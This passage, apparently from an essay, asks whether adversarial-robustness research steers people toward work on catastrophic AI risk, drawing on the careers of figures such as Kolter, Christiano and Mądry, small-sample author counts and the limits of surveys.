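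Kolter's post has lasted longer. When he joined the board in August 2024, OpenAI (2024) cited his work on AI safety, alignment and the robustness of classifiers, so the company evidently saw robustness as a qualification for overseeing safety. Fortune (2025) reports that he chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, a four-person panel that can halt the release of a model it considers unsafe. The committee's concerns range from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage people's mental health, and Kolter stressed that they go beyond existential risk. He also heads Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department and co-founded Gray Swan, an AI security company, according to Datadog's *Zico Kolter*.

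In 2026 Christiano joined Kolter, who had come from robustness research, on the committee. Christiano had spent his career on alignment but had also helped organise a robustness contest. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he takes no part in any OpenAI matters or model evaluations.

### What twenty people can show

Mądry and Andriushchenko both worked on robustness first and on catastrophic risk later. In that sense, the claim that robustness led nobody to catastrophic risk is false. The evidence that robustness caused the change is much weaker, because language models improved enormously between 2020 and 2023, and that could have turned a researcher in almost any part of machine learning toward catastrophic risk.

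The lists can't show which field sends a larger share of its people to this work. Depending on the unclear cases, two to eight of the eight RobustBench authors have worked on catastrophic risk, as have one to six of the six *Zoom In* authors. Better information would not help much with groups this small. Even if the true figures were two of eight and four of six, a gap at least that wide, in either direction, would appear about 28% of the time if those six people were distributed among the fourteen by chance.

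People who write famous papers are also unusual. They get offers from companies and funders that ordinary doctoral students do not, and several were already professors or team leaders when they wrote these papers. A student who published two papers on faster adversarial training and then took a job in advertising is more typical of the people a field recruits, but does not appear on any of these lists.

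A survey could do better if it reached everyone who entered each field in a given year, including those who left, and asked what they had worried about beforehand. Safety organisations tend to survey people they have already reached. In 2018, 80,000 Hours asked its audience whether its podcast, website or coaching had changed their career plans. That can identify people it influenced, but a robustness student who had never heard of AI risk would have had no reason to see the question.
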